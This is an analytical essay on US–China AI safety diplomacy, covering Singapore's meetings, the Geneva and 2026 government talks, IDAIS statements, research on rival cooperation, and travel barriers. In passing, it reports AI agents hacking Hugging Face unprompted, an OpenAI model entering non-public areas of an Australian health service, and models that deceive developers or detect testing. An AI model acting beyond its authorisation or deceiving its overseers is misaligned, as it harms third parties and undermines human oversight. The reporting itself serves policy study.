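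The meetings' influence is most visible in Singapore's own diplomacy. Both editions call for shared reporting of serious AI incidents. In September 2026, Tan named incident reporting as one of a few practical matters countries could agree on. On 28 October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot scheme for it at a virtual leaders' meeting that Norway and Finland hosted, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). But incident reporting was a common proposal before 2025, so Singapore could have taken up the idea without the meetings. The same caution applies to the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September.

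Singapore has meanwhile gone further than its scientists did. On 26 September its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He wants common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution (CNA, 2026, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*). A host that proposes its own rules has more at stake than one that collects research topics, and either power might come to see it as a party to the argument.

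Any interested country or organisation could join Wong's AI incident reporting pilot, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* (2026), so it does not have to wait for a treaty. If American and Chinese developers both began filing reports, Singapore could point to a change in the rivals' conduct. Neither edition of the Consensus has yet been shown to produce such a change.

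## US–China government talks on AI, in Geneva and without a host

The American and Chinese officials missing from Singapore's lists have discussed AI elsewhere. They met in Geneva in May 2024, reached no agreement and never held a second round. In 2026 they met in New York, Washington and Shenzhen with no third country involved, and agreed on a dialogue and a channel for warning each other about incidents. The talks held in the two countries look more productive than those in Geneva, but the presidents' priorities, the negotiators' rank and the technology had also changed.

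### Experts and companies met first

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Participants have discussed military uses of AI and worked on a shared glossary so that both sides would define terms the same way.

Companies joined in 2023, when people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October, according to a Financial Times report the following January. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions, and none of China's large AI companies took part. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that works mainly on conflicts in the Middle East, convened the meetings. The American, British and Chinese governments knew about them, but Switzerland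 apparently provided only the location.

A few weeks after the October meeting, President Joe Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, and agreed that government experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The unofficial talks may have helped, since they showed that such a conversation was possible. But the Bletchley summit had taken place two weeks before Biden and Xi met, and a year of rapid progress since the release of ChatGPT had given both governments enough reason to talk.

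### Geneva, 14 May 2024

Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, arranged the government talks during a visit to Bangkok in January 2024, according to Swissinfo's *Geneva to host US-China talks on the risks of AI*. The decision to talk had come from a summit in the United States, and the two sides settled the details in Thailand, so Geneva was only the venue.

Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, both responsible for technology, led the American delegation, which also included Commerce Department officials. The White House readout lists six Chinese bodies: the foreign, science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The senior Chinese diplomat was the foreign ministry's head of North American affairs, not a technology specialist.

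US officials told reporters before the talks that they expected no joint statement or other "deliverables", according to Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China*. The two sides would exchange initial thoughts on technical risks and describe what each was doing at home. The officials ruled out joint work on frontier research and any negotiation over American "technology protection policies", which include the controls on chip exports.

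Each government published its own account, which included its own complaints and left out the other's. The United States called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). China's foreign ministry also called the exchange constructive, but said China had objected to American restrictions on its AI sector and wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance. The accounts agree on little except that the two sides discussed risk.

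When Sullivan visited Beijing in August 2024, the two governments said they would hold a second round of talks at a suitable time, but they had not done so when Biden left office in January 2025. The American election probably made both sides reluctant to commit to a new forum. China also had little to gain from talks that excluded chip controls, the AI issue it complained about most. Neither problem was caused by meeting in Geneva, and a more active host could not have solved either one.

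When Biden and Xi met in Lima that November, both affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, according to the White House. They were in the city for a summit of leaders from 21 Asia-Pacific economies. Peru hosted the summit but did not mediate between the United States and China.

### From Beijing to New York, 2026

Donald Trump's second administration did not continue the Geneva talks at first. AI returned to the agenda when he met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed to a new round of talks, but *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) says they discussed the idea without formalising it. An agreement in principle without a date or an agenda would fit both accounts.

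Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng held the first session four months later, on 20 September, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said the AI dialogue had taken place within the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations. Finance and trade officials were now handling AI, which diplomats and security officials had handled in Geneva.

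Bessent proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that he told CNBC he wanted a common understanding of the main dangers, including AI agents that escape control and attacks by non-state groups. In July, for example, about 700 OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without anyone telling them to. Chow adds that concern in both countries had grown since April, when Anthropic released a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities.

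This roughly fits Zartman's theory of ripeness. Two governments that had shown little interest in AI talks for most of two years began them within months of events that alarmed both. The talks began even though, less than two weeks before the New York meeting, American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of copying American models.

### Two names for one dialogue

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. Each government then published its own text on AI, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The texts are nearly identical, but the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both said the dialogue was for exchanging views on risks and benefits. Both also announced a channel for communicating about incidents, which the White House called "SI incidents"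 and the Chinese government called "AI incidents".

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese government did not follow any such agreement in its own text, or in its November readout, which described Xi as speaking of artificial intelligence and Trump of super intelligence.

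The choice of term could matter in an emergency, though it may be only a matter of taste, since officials on both sides seem to know what the other means. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, so that heading would not require a government to report a customer-service chatbot that leaked data, while "AI incidents" might. Berkowitz notes that neither government has explained which incidents would justify using the channel, or what one side would have to tell the other.

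Even so, the September texts went further than the Geneva readouts. The two governments had described their 2024 talks differently, but now they announced the same two commitments in almost the same words. CBS News reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. But The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes Xi urging safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs on the technology.

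### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Both governments had said that the next exchange would happen by or in November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for pre-release testing of advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would have gone well beyond the Geneva talks, where the Americans had ruled out technical collaboration. Yet a week later the governments had not announced a separate date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

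It is not clear that a separate round ever took place. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), Trump and Xi met for about an hour. They also had trade, farm exports, Iran and Taiwan to discuss, so if their conversation was the November round, it left little time for AI. He Lifeng attended the meeting and Bessent was on the trip, so the two men who had opened the dialogue in New York could have continued it in Shenzhen. But neither the Chinese readout nor Bessent's later account mentions such a session.

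Reports of what they agreed on AI come in three versions.

- **Xi's appeal.** The Chinese readout by Yang and Wang (2026), in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), has Xi calling on both countries to communicate more, guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control at all times. It presents this as Xi's view, not as something Trump accepted.
- **Trump's "minimum guardrails".** Trump told NBC that the two leaders thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails, but that "we didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls this an agreement, which is generous. The Chinese readout has nothing like it, and on the same day Trump said he would not allow strong regulation of the technology.
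- **Bessent's military agreement.** The Chinese readout does not mention the agreement on humans in military decisions that Bessent announced the next day.

Bessent also described the military agreement in two different ways, according to AsiaOne's quotations. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", but also that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. If a commander ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then picked its own targets, the second version would allow it because a human started the operation, while the first would seem to forbid it.

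The Shenzhen agreement would be broader than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons because it would also cover conventional forces. It is also much less certain, since one participant described it on television in two versions and the other government has published nothing that matches. Neither country could easily check whether the other was complying, because the same weapon can work with or without a person approving each shot.

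*Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (Ordoñez, 2026) reports that Trump came home with little to announce beyond a joint statement of unity on some issues. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) stresses how far apart the leaders were on AI governance. The incident channel agreed in September therefore remains the year's most concrete result, although nobody has said publicly who staffs it.

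### The case for doing without a host

One argument that hosts are now unnecessary is that presidents and senior ministers can commit their governments, which no scientist in Singapore can do. Fey and Ramsay's result about uninformed go-betweens also supports this view.

Speed is another reason to talk directly. If a Chinese model began attacking American hospitals, or an American model began attacking Chinese ones, officials would want to know within hours whether the attack was deliberate. Passing messages through a third country would take longer and could garble technical details.

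Direct contact also lets each side form its own view of the other. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, told an audience in July that talks show Washington where China is going with AI and where it is failing. She added that a country that cuts itself off cannot understand its rival's vulnerability, "much less how to exploit it". Her argument for talking is also a reason for Chinese officials to be careful about what they say. Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that Beijing nonetheless voiced public support for the talks after the Washington summit.

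### What direct talks leave out

The incident channel needs definitions, and the two governments have not published any. Christopher LaRoche, quoted by EconoTimes from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that they have no agreed criteria for when to notify each other or how to respond. One side could then mistake a technical failure for an attack. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told Lim and Kok that the two countries could start with named contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures. Classifying incidents is work for specialists, and scientists meeting in a third country could draft a scheme.

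The alert system also lacks private-sector involvement, which Manoj Harjani, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, calls a key gap. Developers will usually be the first to know that a model has misbehaved, and officials can pass on only what developers tell them. The Singapore meeting of May 2026 brought together company staff from both countries. But there is no sign so far that anyone has used it, or any other meeting, to write definitions for the channel, so a contribution from hosts is still only a possibility.

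A channel between the US and China excludes other states. In June 2026, during an internal OpenAI exercise, one of the company's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Because the incident involved an American company and an Australian victim, even a perfect US–China channel would not have helped Australia. This is the best argument for Singapore's proposed open reporting scheme, and it would hold even if US–China relations were excellent.

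They may not stay excellent. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023 the Pentagon said that China had declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon. Both times the two countries had ways to contact each other, but China chose not to answer.

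The present arrangement has two weak points. It began inside the trade consultations, so a breakdown over tariffs could also end the AI talks. It also relies heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

A host state cannot make a government talk. Unofficial meetings may continue when official ones stop, and the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue survived several bad periods in US–China relations, but that took two determined institutions rather than a host state. When official talks stop, a host can at most offer a respectable place to resume them.

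### Why two episodes cannot isolate the venue

| Meeting | Who led | What came of it | Did both governments report the same result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Senior officials | An exchange of views | Only that they had talked |
| New York, September 2026 | Treasury secretary and vice-premier | A plan to meet again, an American proposal for alerts | Both confirmed a first dialogue |
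| Washington, September 2026 | Presidents | A dialogue and an incident channel | Yes, under different names |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Presidents | Reported agreement on humans in military decisions | No |

The participants' rank explains the outcomes in the table at least as well as the venue does. Officials exchanged views in Geneva and took only a preliminary step in New York, while the firmest commitments came when the presidents met. Geneva and Lima are both in third countries, but Biden and Xi went further in Lima than their officials had in Geneva six months before.

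Several other things changed between 2024 and 2026. The United States had a different president, and the Treasury led instead of the White House's technology staff. Models had become more dangerous, and one set of agents had carried out a real attack. The Americans had intended the Geneva talks to produce nothing, but they brought a proposal to New York. With only two episodes to compare, any of these differences, or the venue, could by itself explain the better result.

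The trade talks are a fairer comparison because the president and the lead negotiators stayed the same. Bessent and He met five times in third countries in 2025: in Geneva in May, London in June, Stockholm in July, Madrid in September and Kuala Lumpur in October. In Geneva, each side agreed to cut its tariffs on the other by 115 percentage points for 90 days. In Kuala Lumpur, they prepared the truce that Trump and Xi settled later that month in South Korea. By September 2026, Bessent and He could meet in a New York bank to discuss extending the truce.

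The two governments got results both abroad and at home, so neutral ground was not essential. The host did not have to be neutral either, since China sent its vice-premier to Britain, Sweden and Spain, which all belong to NATO. The order of the meetings fits the idea that a host mainly provides political cover. In the spring of 2025, with American tariffs on Chinese goods at 145%, neither government could easily have been seen travelling to the other's capital to ask for relief. That difficulty had gone once the presidents were exchanging visits.

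It also means that a simple count would be unfair to third countries. Rivals meet in each other's cities when the worst is over, and in third countries when relations are bad and agreement is hard, much as mediators get the hardest conflicts. The trade truce now runs until 10 January 2027. If it lapses and the presidents stop visiting each other, the AI dialogue will have to move to a third country, continue in the two countries themselves or stop. What happens then would be better evidence of how much hosts matter than anything so far.

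## Research lists and calls for rules: what joint texts say

Chinese and Western scientists have signed two kinds of joint text on AI safety. In Singapore they listed research topics. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of private meetings, they asked governments for limits on AI and for institutions to enforce them. Many of the same people signed both. Staff of American AI companies have been much more willing to back the research list than the calls for limits. There is little sign that either kind of text has changed what the American or Chinese government does.

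### Five dialogues without a host government

Four computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit opened. Bengio works in Montreal, Russell in California, and Yao and Zhang at Tsinghua. FAR.AI ran the meeting with Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The Safe AI Forum now runs the series. It began as a FAR.AI project and became independent in late 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

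The scientists' requests changed from meeting to meeting. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* describes the first four meetings. At Ditchley Park, they called for global coordination on research and governance. In Beijing, in March 2024, they proposed red lines, meaning abilities that no AI system should have. In Venice that September, they turned to how governments could enforce these limits and prepare for emergencies. In Shanghai, in July 2025, they warned that some systems already deceive their developers, and asked for an international body to coordinate standards.

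An Oxford University institute co-hosted the fifth meeting in London in 2026. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the participants focused on cyberattacks and biological misuse. They warned that within a year, groups with very little technical skill would have some of a state's cyberattack abilities.

Meeting in a rival's own country made it easier to reach that country's decision-makers. In both Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives. In Venice, their audience was policymakers and other experts, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. A third country may be easier for both sides to visit, but most of the people who would have to act on a statement live elsewhere.

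### Who signed

In the first four statements, people at institutions in mainland China made up 4 of the 19 signatories at Ditchley Park, 13 of 24 in Beijing, 11 of 31 in Venice and 15 of 32 in Shanghai. The lowest of these shares, 21%, is higher than the 18% share in Singapore in 2026.

Only one employee of a leading American developer, Sam Bowman of Anthropic, signed any of the four statements. Singapore's 2025 list included eleven people from six such companies, counting xAI. This fits the view that companies will discuss research, but not rules, with a rival. But Chinese companies behaved differently. The chief executives of the AI developers Zhipu and RealAI and the head of research at ByteDance signed the Beijing red lines two years before any Chinese company appeared on Singapore's list. They may have found it easier to sign at home. The lists also do not show which companies the organisers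 invited.

The leading figures are largely the same in both series. Six of the eight people who planned the 2025 Singapore meeting had already signed an IDAIS statement, and at least eight of the 14 members of the 2026 steering committee have signed one. Singapore's officials also signed IDAIS statements. Kwok-Yan Lam, who heads its AI safety institute, signed in Beijing and Venice, and Ong Chen Hui, a senior executive of the agency that organised the Singapore meetings, signed in Venice. The Singapore Consensus leaves out rules because they fall outside its scope, and its contributors do not necessarily oppose them.

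### What they asked for

| Subject | International Dialogues | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Developers should spend a third of their AI research budget on safety, and governments should fund outside research in at least the same proportion (Ditchley Park) | Governments and companies should invest more in safety research |
| Dangerous abilities | No system should replicate or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, or help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction (Beijing) | Researchers should work out "clear, operationalizable red lines" and how to test for them |
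| Proof of safety | Developers must show their national authorities that a system will not cross the lines (Venice) | Researchers should develop ways for developers to prove their claims |
| Emergencies | National safety authorities should prepare together under international agreements (Venice) | Researchers should study how to respond to incidents, with shared reporting of serious ones |
| Misuse | States should recognise a common threat and coordinate prevention (London) | Researchers should build harder tests of cyberattack abilities and faster ways to repair software |

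*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes the most specific request in the table, a target for developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety. The most forceful request came from Venice, where, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the scientists suggested that countries could refuse market access to those who break global standards.

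The red lines are firm, but compliance with them is hard to measure. DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development 'red lines'* (2024) reports that the first would bar any system from copying or improving itself unless a human explicitly approves and helps. Developers now use AI for much of their own research, so a regulator would have to decide how much checking counts as approval, such as whether an engineer who accepts a thousand AI-written changes at once without reading them has approved them.

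The Singapore group set no spending target and proposed no penalties, but it was more exact about what must be measured. For example, it called for tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues say the 2026 edition is "not a policy document", though they added a note sorting the research topics by policy area, such as child safety and biological security.

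### What followed

The IDAIS requests have mostly not been met. Nearly three years after the Ditchley Park meeting, Bengio and colleagues wrote that investment in AI's capabilities still outpaces safety efforts. The red line on cyberattacks did not prevent OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face in July 2026. The US–China incident channel partly resembles the emergency agreements that the scientists proposed in Venice, but they wanted national safety authorities to work together. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) describes the channel as an open line between Bessent and He Lifeng with no standing technical staff.

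Scientists keep asking for rules, which suggests that governments have not met the request. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a petition launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked for an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026, but governments had not reached one by early December. In October, about 400 researchers called for an international body to enforce safety standards, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

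The case that the statements have had some influence is strongest for China. Ya-Qin Zhang said after the Venice meeting that many governments, including China's, had used them as a reference when writing policy, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Zhang co-founded the series, so his claim is not independent evidence.

Some official Chinese statements use similar wording. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, a research institute that campaigns for limits on AI, quotes Xi calling that year for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for early warning and emergency response systems. The chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) uses much the same language. Chinese officials could have taken these ideas from the dialogues, but they could also have taken them from the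 Bletchley summit or from their own scientists. MIRI traces Chinese interest in global AI governance back to at least 2017, six years before the first dialogue.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, describes a slower kind of influence, in which ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems without a treaty. It cites the creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association as evidence of this, and as a victory for Chinese policy experts who had long warned of catastrophic risks. The dialogues are one of several possible routes for such ideas. By July 2025, the association was hosting a session on safety at China's main AI conference, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*.

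The Singapore Consensus has had no clearer effect on the two governments, but it also asked less of them.

### Which research could rivals share?

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked for safety research that rivals could do together without helping each other to build stronger AI. They ran no experiment, but judged four areas of research against four risks:

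- The work could make dangerous AI more capable everywhere.
- It could help the rival to catch up or pull ahead.
- It could expose other secrets. Studying how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure, for instance, could mean describing that infrastructure.
- It could give one side a chance to do harm, such as by planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

The two areas they found easiest were methods for verifying claims and shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They were more wary of shared computing infrastructure and tests of what a model can do (evaluations). Testers try to bring out a model's best performance, and the techniques they use can also improve the product. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their systems.

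Verification reveals less because it starts from a claim someone has already made. Suppose a developer says it trained a model with no more than a certain amount of computing power. A rival's inspectors only have to confirm or refute this, and in doing so they learn nothing about how to build a better model.

An inspection could still reveal too much. Inspectors who enter a data centre to check its chips may also see how the owner protects them. If the two countries design the checking equipment together, one of them might build in a secret flaw that lets it cheat and still pass. Bucknall and colleagues suggest designing such equipment in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. They also cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries could fly over each other's territory using only certified sensors whose resolution was fixed in advance.

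Protocols carry little technical risk, but they are easier to politicise. The paper points out that governments and companies already use international standards bodies to promote their own interests.

Bucknall and colleagues compared the risks of cooperation but not its benefits, so a topic they judged safe could also be useless. None of the 22 authors listed a Chinese institution, and Beijing might rank the risks differently. It might, for example, worry more about foreign inspectors than about helping American developers, who are already ahead. Much cooperation also happens without a host. According to the paper, American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China since 2017 than with those in any other foreign country.

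### Where American and Chinese documents overlap

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in what each country tells its own people. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments, companies and legal scholars, deliberately leaving out international declarations. Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line and marked 430 passages about AI risks or ways of governing AI. Two of them then separately graded the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and discussed any differences until they agreed.

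The documents overlapped more on risks than on what to do about them. Of eight kinds of risk, only privacy had weak overlap. The governance topics with weak overlap included legal liability, what developers must disclose, and controls on data and computing power. This supports the case for starting with technical questions.

American and Chinese documents overlapped most on fairly uncontroversial subjects. Both countries want AI to be reliable, want users to know when and how it affects them, and favour consulting companies, academics and the public. They agreed less on the dangers that prompted the Singapore and IDAIS meetings. American documents discussed loss of human control far more often than Chinese ones.

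The same word could also mean different things. Both countries required tests of AI models, but the Chinese tests focused more on politically sensitive content and the American ones on weapons and cyberattacks. One Chinese benchmark covered hazardous chemicals, but grouped them with gambling and pornography. American companies wanted outside auditors as an independent check, whereas Alibaba suggested them for developers that could not do the testing themselves.

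Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that officials discuss national security tests and ways to keep dangerous AI from non-state groups, and leave ordinary product safety to standards bodies. The official talks of 2026 have moved in that direction, though recent attacks are a more likely reason than their paper.

The American half of the study soon became outdated. Of its 189 passages, 161 came from the executive branch, and a major source was President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which the Trump administration has since cancelled. The researchers did not measure how consistently different readers would classify the same passage. Saad Siddiqui, one of the lead authors, works for the Safe AI Forum and also co-led the paper with Bucknall, so both studies come partly from people who organise such dialogues.

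### Should a meeting stay technical?

The main argument for a technical agenda is that rivals will accept it. Bengio and colleagues write that agreeing on research priorities often "serves every party at little to no competitive cost", and the turnout of American companies in Singapore supports this claim. Some technical work also has to come first, because a government cannot enforce a limit that nobody can measure. Good technical work can still be used later if governments are not yet ready to act on it, as happened with the Group of Scientific Experts' design for monitoring nuclear tests.

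Critics reply that for some dangers, measures exist but the will to use them is lacking. For example, the contributors to the 2026 Singapore text consider the science on sexual images of children and images made without consent comparatively mature, but say that common standards and their adoption are missing. Russell, who helped plan both Singapore meetings, argued for rules after the Ditchley Park meeting. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* quotes him as saying that if developers cannot show that their systems are safe, "they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop".

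Another objection is that experts who agree on technical questions may stop agreeing once a rule depends on the answers. Suppose a treaty banned any model that could copy itself to another computer in more than 10% of attempts, and one model did so in 3 of 20 trials. The observed rate is 15%, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. The government whose company built the model could ask for more tests and its rival could demand a ban, both in good faith. Without the treaty, scientists on both sides would probably agree that the result was uncertain. The experts of 1958 divided along national lines in this way once a treaty depended on their formulas.

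Even if this objection is right, technical meetings would still be useful, since a treaty would need the tests anyway. But it suggests that scientists should agree on the number of trials and how to treat borderline results before anyone knows whose model will fail.

Company staff sometimes do address governance. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development if necessary. But they were petitioning a government, not negotiating a text with a rival's scientists.

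A host probably gains most by keeping the two kinds of meeting separate. If Singapore had put red lines on its agenda, it might have lost some of the American companies, and scientists could already call for red lines elsewhere. A host could still choose research topics that a future agreement would need. Verification is the best choice because Bucknall and colleagues consider it relatively safe to share, the Venice participants asked for it, and it is already on Singapore's list.

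### What a shared text can prove

A joint text is better evidence of what its signatories would accept than of what they want. It is weakest as evidence of what their governments intend.

Bengio, Russell and Yao signed both the Singapore Consensus, which lists research priorities, and the Beijing statement, which calls for bans. They wanted both research and bans, but each text records only the part of their views that suited the meeting. Someone who read just one of the texts might conclude that they wanted only research or only bans.

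Official wording can also change quickly. A Chinese safety standard published in February 2024 mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft left this out. Siddiqui and colleagues do not report why. The drafters may have stopped worrying about the danger, covered it in another document or decided not to draw attention to it, and comparing the two versions cannot show which.

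Kydd's point about cheap talk also applies to joint texts. A government that means to restrain its AI companies can sign the same sentence about human control as one that only wants its rival to restrain its own. The two would respond differently to a request to admit foreign inspectors to a data centre, because only the first would have a reason to accept the intrusion.

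## Who can attend: visas, travel advice and sanctions

A third country can bring rivals together only if people from both sides can travel there. Of the four main hosts, Singapore is the easiest for Chinese researchers to enter. US entry rules also give scientists of many nationalities a reason to prefer meetings elsewhere. But leading AI staff at Chinese companies reportedly now need official approval to go abroad, which no host country can grant.

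The table lists the main barriers. Two concern the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest AI research conferences, run by an American foundation.

| Measure | Date | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US revocation of some Chinese student visas, and closer checks on all Chinese applicants | May 2025 | No recorded repeal |
| US entry bans or limits for 39 countries | June 2025, extended in December 2025 | In force as of September |
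| US four-year limit on student and exchange visas | Announced July 2026 | China has reserved the right to retaliate |
| Chinese approval requirement for leading AI staff at private firms | Reported May 2026 | Reportedly extended to their families |
| Chinese exit bans for breaking technology export rules | 15 September 2026 | In force |
| NeurIPS ban on papers from many institutions under US sanctions | 23 March 2026 | Withdrawn after four days |
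| Chinese refusal to fund travel to NeurIPS 2026 | 27 March 2026 | Still in place in April |

### American visas and entry bans

In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the United States would "aggressively" revoke the visas of Chinese students, including those with links to the Communist Party or in "critical fields". More than 270,000 Chinese students were in the country in 2023–24, according to Fortune (2025). Under the same announcement, the State Department would examine all future visa applications from China and Hong Kong more closely. This matters more for conferences because it includes visitors. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOS announces visa revocations for Chinese students* (2025) lists the directive as final and records no later change.

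Published totals of revoked US visas give little indication of how many researchers lost one. The State Department had revoked more than 175,000 visas by 10 August 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. revokes over 175,000 visas since Trump's second term began* (2026), and over 300,000 by 20 October, according to CNA's *Trump administration says it has revoked over 300,000 visas* (2026). The average pace rose from about 300 a day before 10 August to about 1,750 a day after it. But these figures cover all nationalities and occupations, and the department attributed most of the revocations up to August to encounters with the police over offences such as assault, drunk driving and theft.

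The Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump's Travel Ban and Visa Pause, by Country* lists 39 countries whose citizens face US entry restrictions. China is not on the list, but the restrictions can affect other invitees. For example, Singapore chairs ASEAN's working group on AI governance, and citizens of Laos, an ASEAN member, face a full ban. A separate visa freeze for 75 countries applied to immigrants, not conference visitors, and a federal court struck it down in August 2026.

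American rules can also discourage people from attending meetings outside the United States. A Chinese doctoral student in California can fly to Singapore without a visa but may need a new American visa to return. The four-year limit adds uncertainty because many doctorates take longer. *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules* (Chen, 2026) quotes a Chinese student who had planned a computer science doctorate in the United States and now faced a dilemma.

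Researchers who already live permanently in the United States worry instead about being investigated for links to China. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor now in private practice, said in June 2026 that he was seeing a "large uptick" in such investigations. Some of the researchers had had their homes searched or been stopped at the border. *‘China Initiative 2.0’* (Seth, 2026) reports that most cases had not led to charges. Fisher compared the investigations to the China Initiative, a 2018–2022 programme against alleged Chinese espionage that critics accused of singling out scholars of Chinese descent. His account cannot show how common such cases are, because a lawyer mostly meets people who are in trouble. But if contact with Chinese colleagues attracts investigators, holding the meeting in a third country gives an American scientist little protection.

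### Permission to leave China

Chinese agencies have begun to require leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before traveling abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), which relied on anonymous sources. Some other Chinese researchers had faced such limits for years. In September, the Slovenian technology magazine Monitor's *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026) ("Top AI experts may not travel abroad") reported that the requirement now covered spouses and children, as well as short private trips.

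Bloomberg's report appeared a week after Singapore's May 2026 meeting, whose list included people from five Chinese companies. If those companies are absent from the next meeting, the travel limits will be an obvious possible explanation, though the companies might also have lost interest.

If a Chinese engineer needs permission to go to Singapore, attending shows that some official was willing to allow the trip. Outsiders learn a little about Beijing's attitude, but the engineer has more reason to be careful in conversation, which weakens one of the main advantages of unofficial talks.

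China's new exit and entry regulation is a separate, narrower measure. Under Article 4, in a translation published by Sinocism, the commerce ministry and other departments may stop citizens who have broken export or technology trade rules from leaving if the violation could endanger industrial or technological security. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that people who commit crimes against national security while abroad can face an exit ban of six months to three years after they return. The clause on technology sets no time limit.

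Song and Guan, lawyers who analysed the regulation for technology companies, stress that officials may bar people from leaving only for an actual violation, not merely because of their occupation or employer. The reported approval system depends on a person's job, so it must have a basis other than this regulation. China's internet regulator has said that ordinary travellers have nothing to fear. Scientists may still struggle to tell whether explaining an unpublished method to a foreign colleague counts as exporting technology, and the safest course is to discuss only published work.

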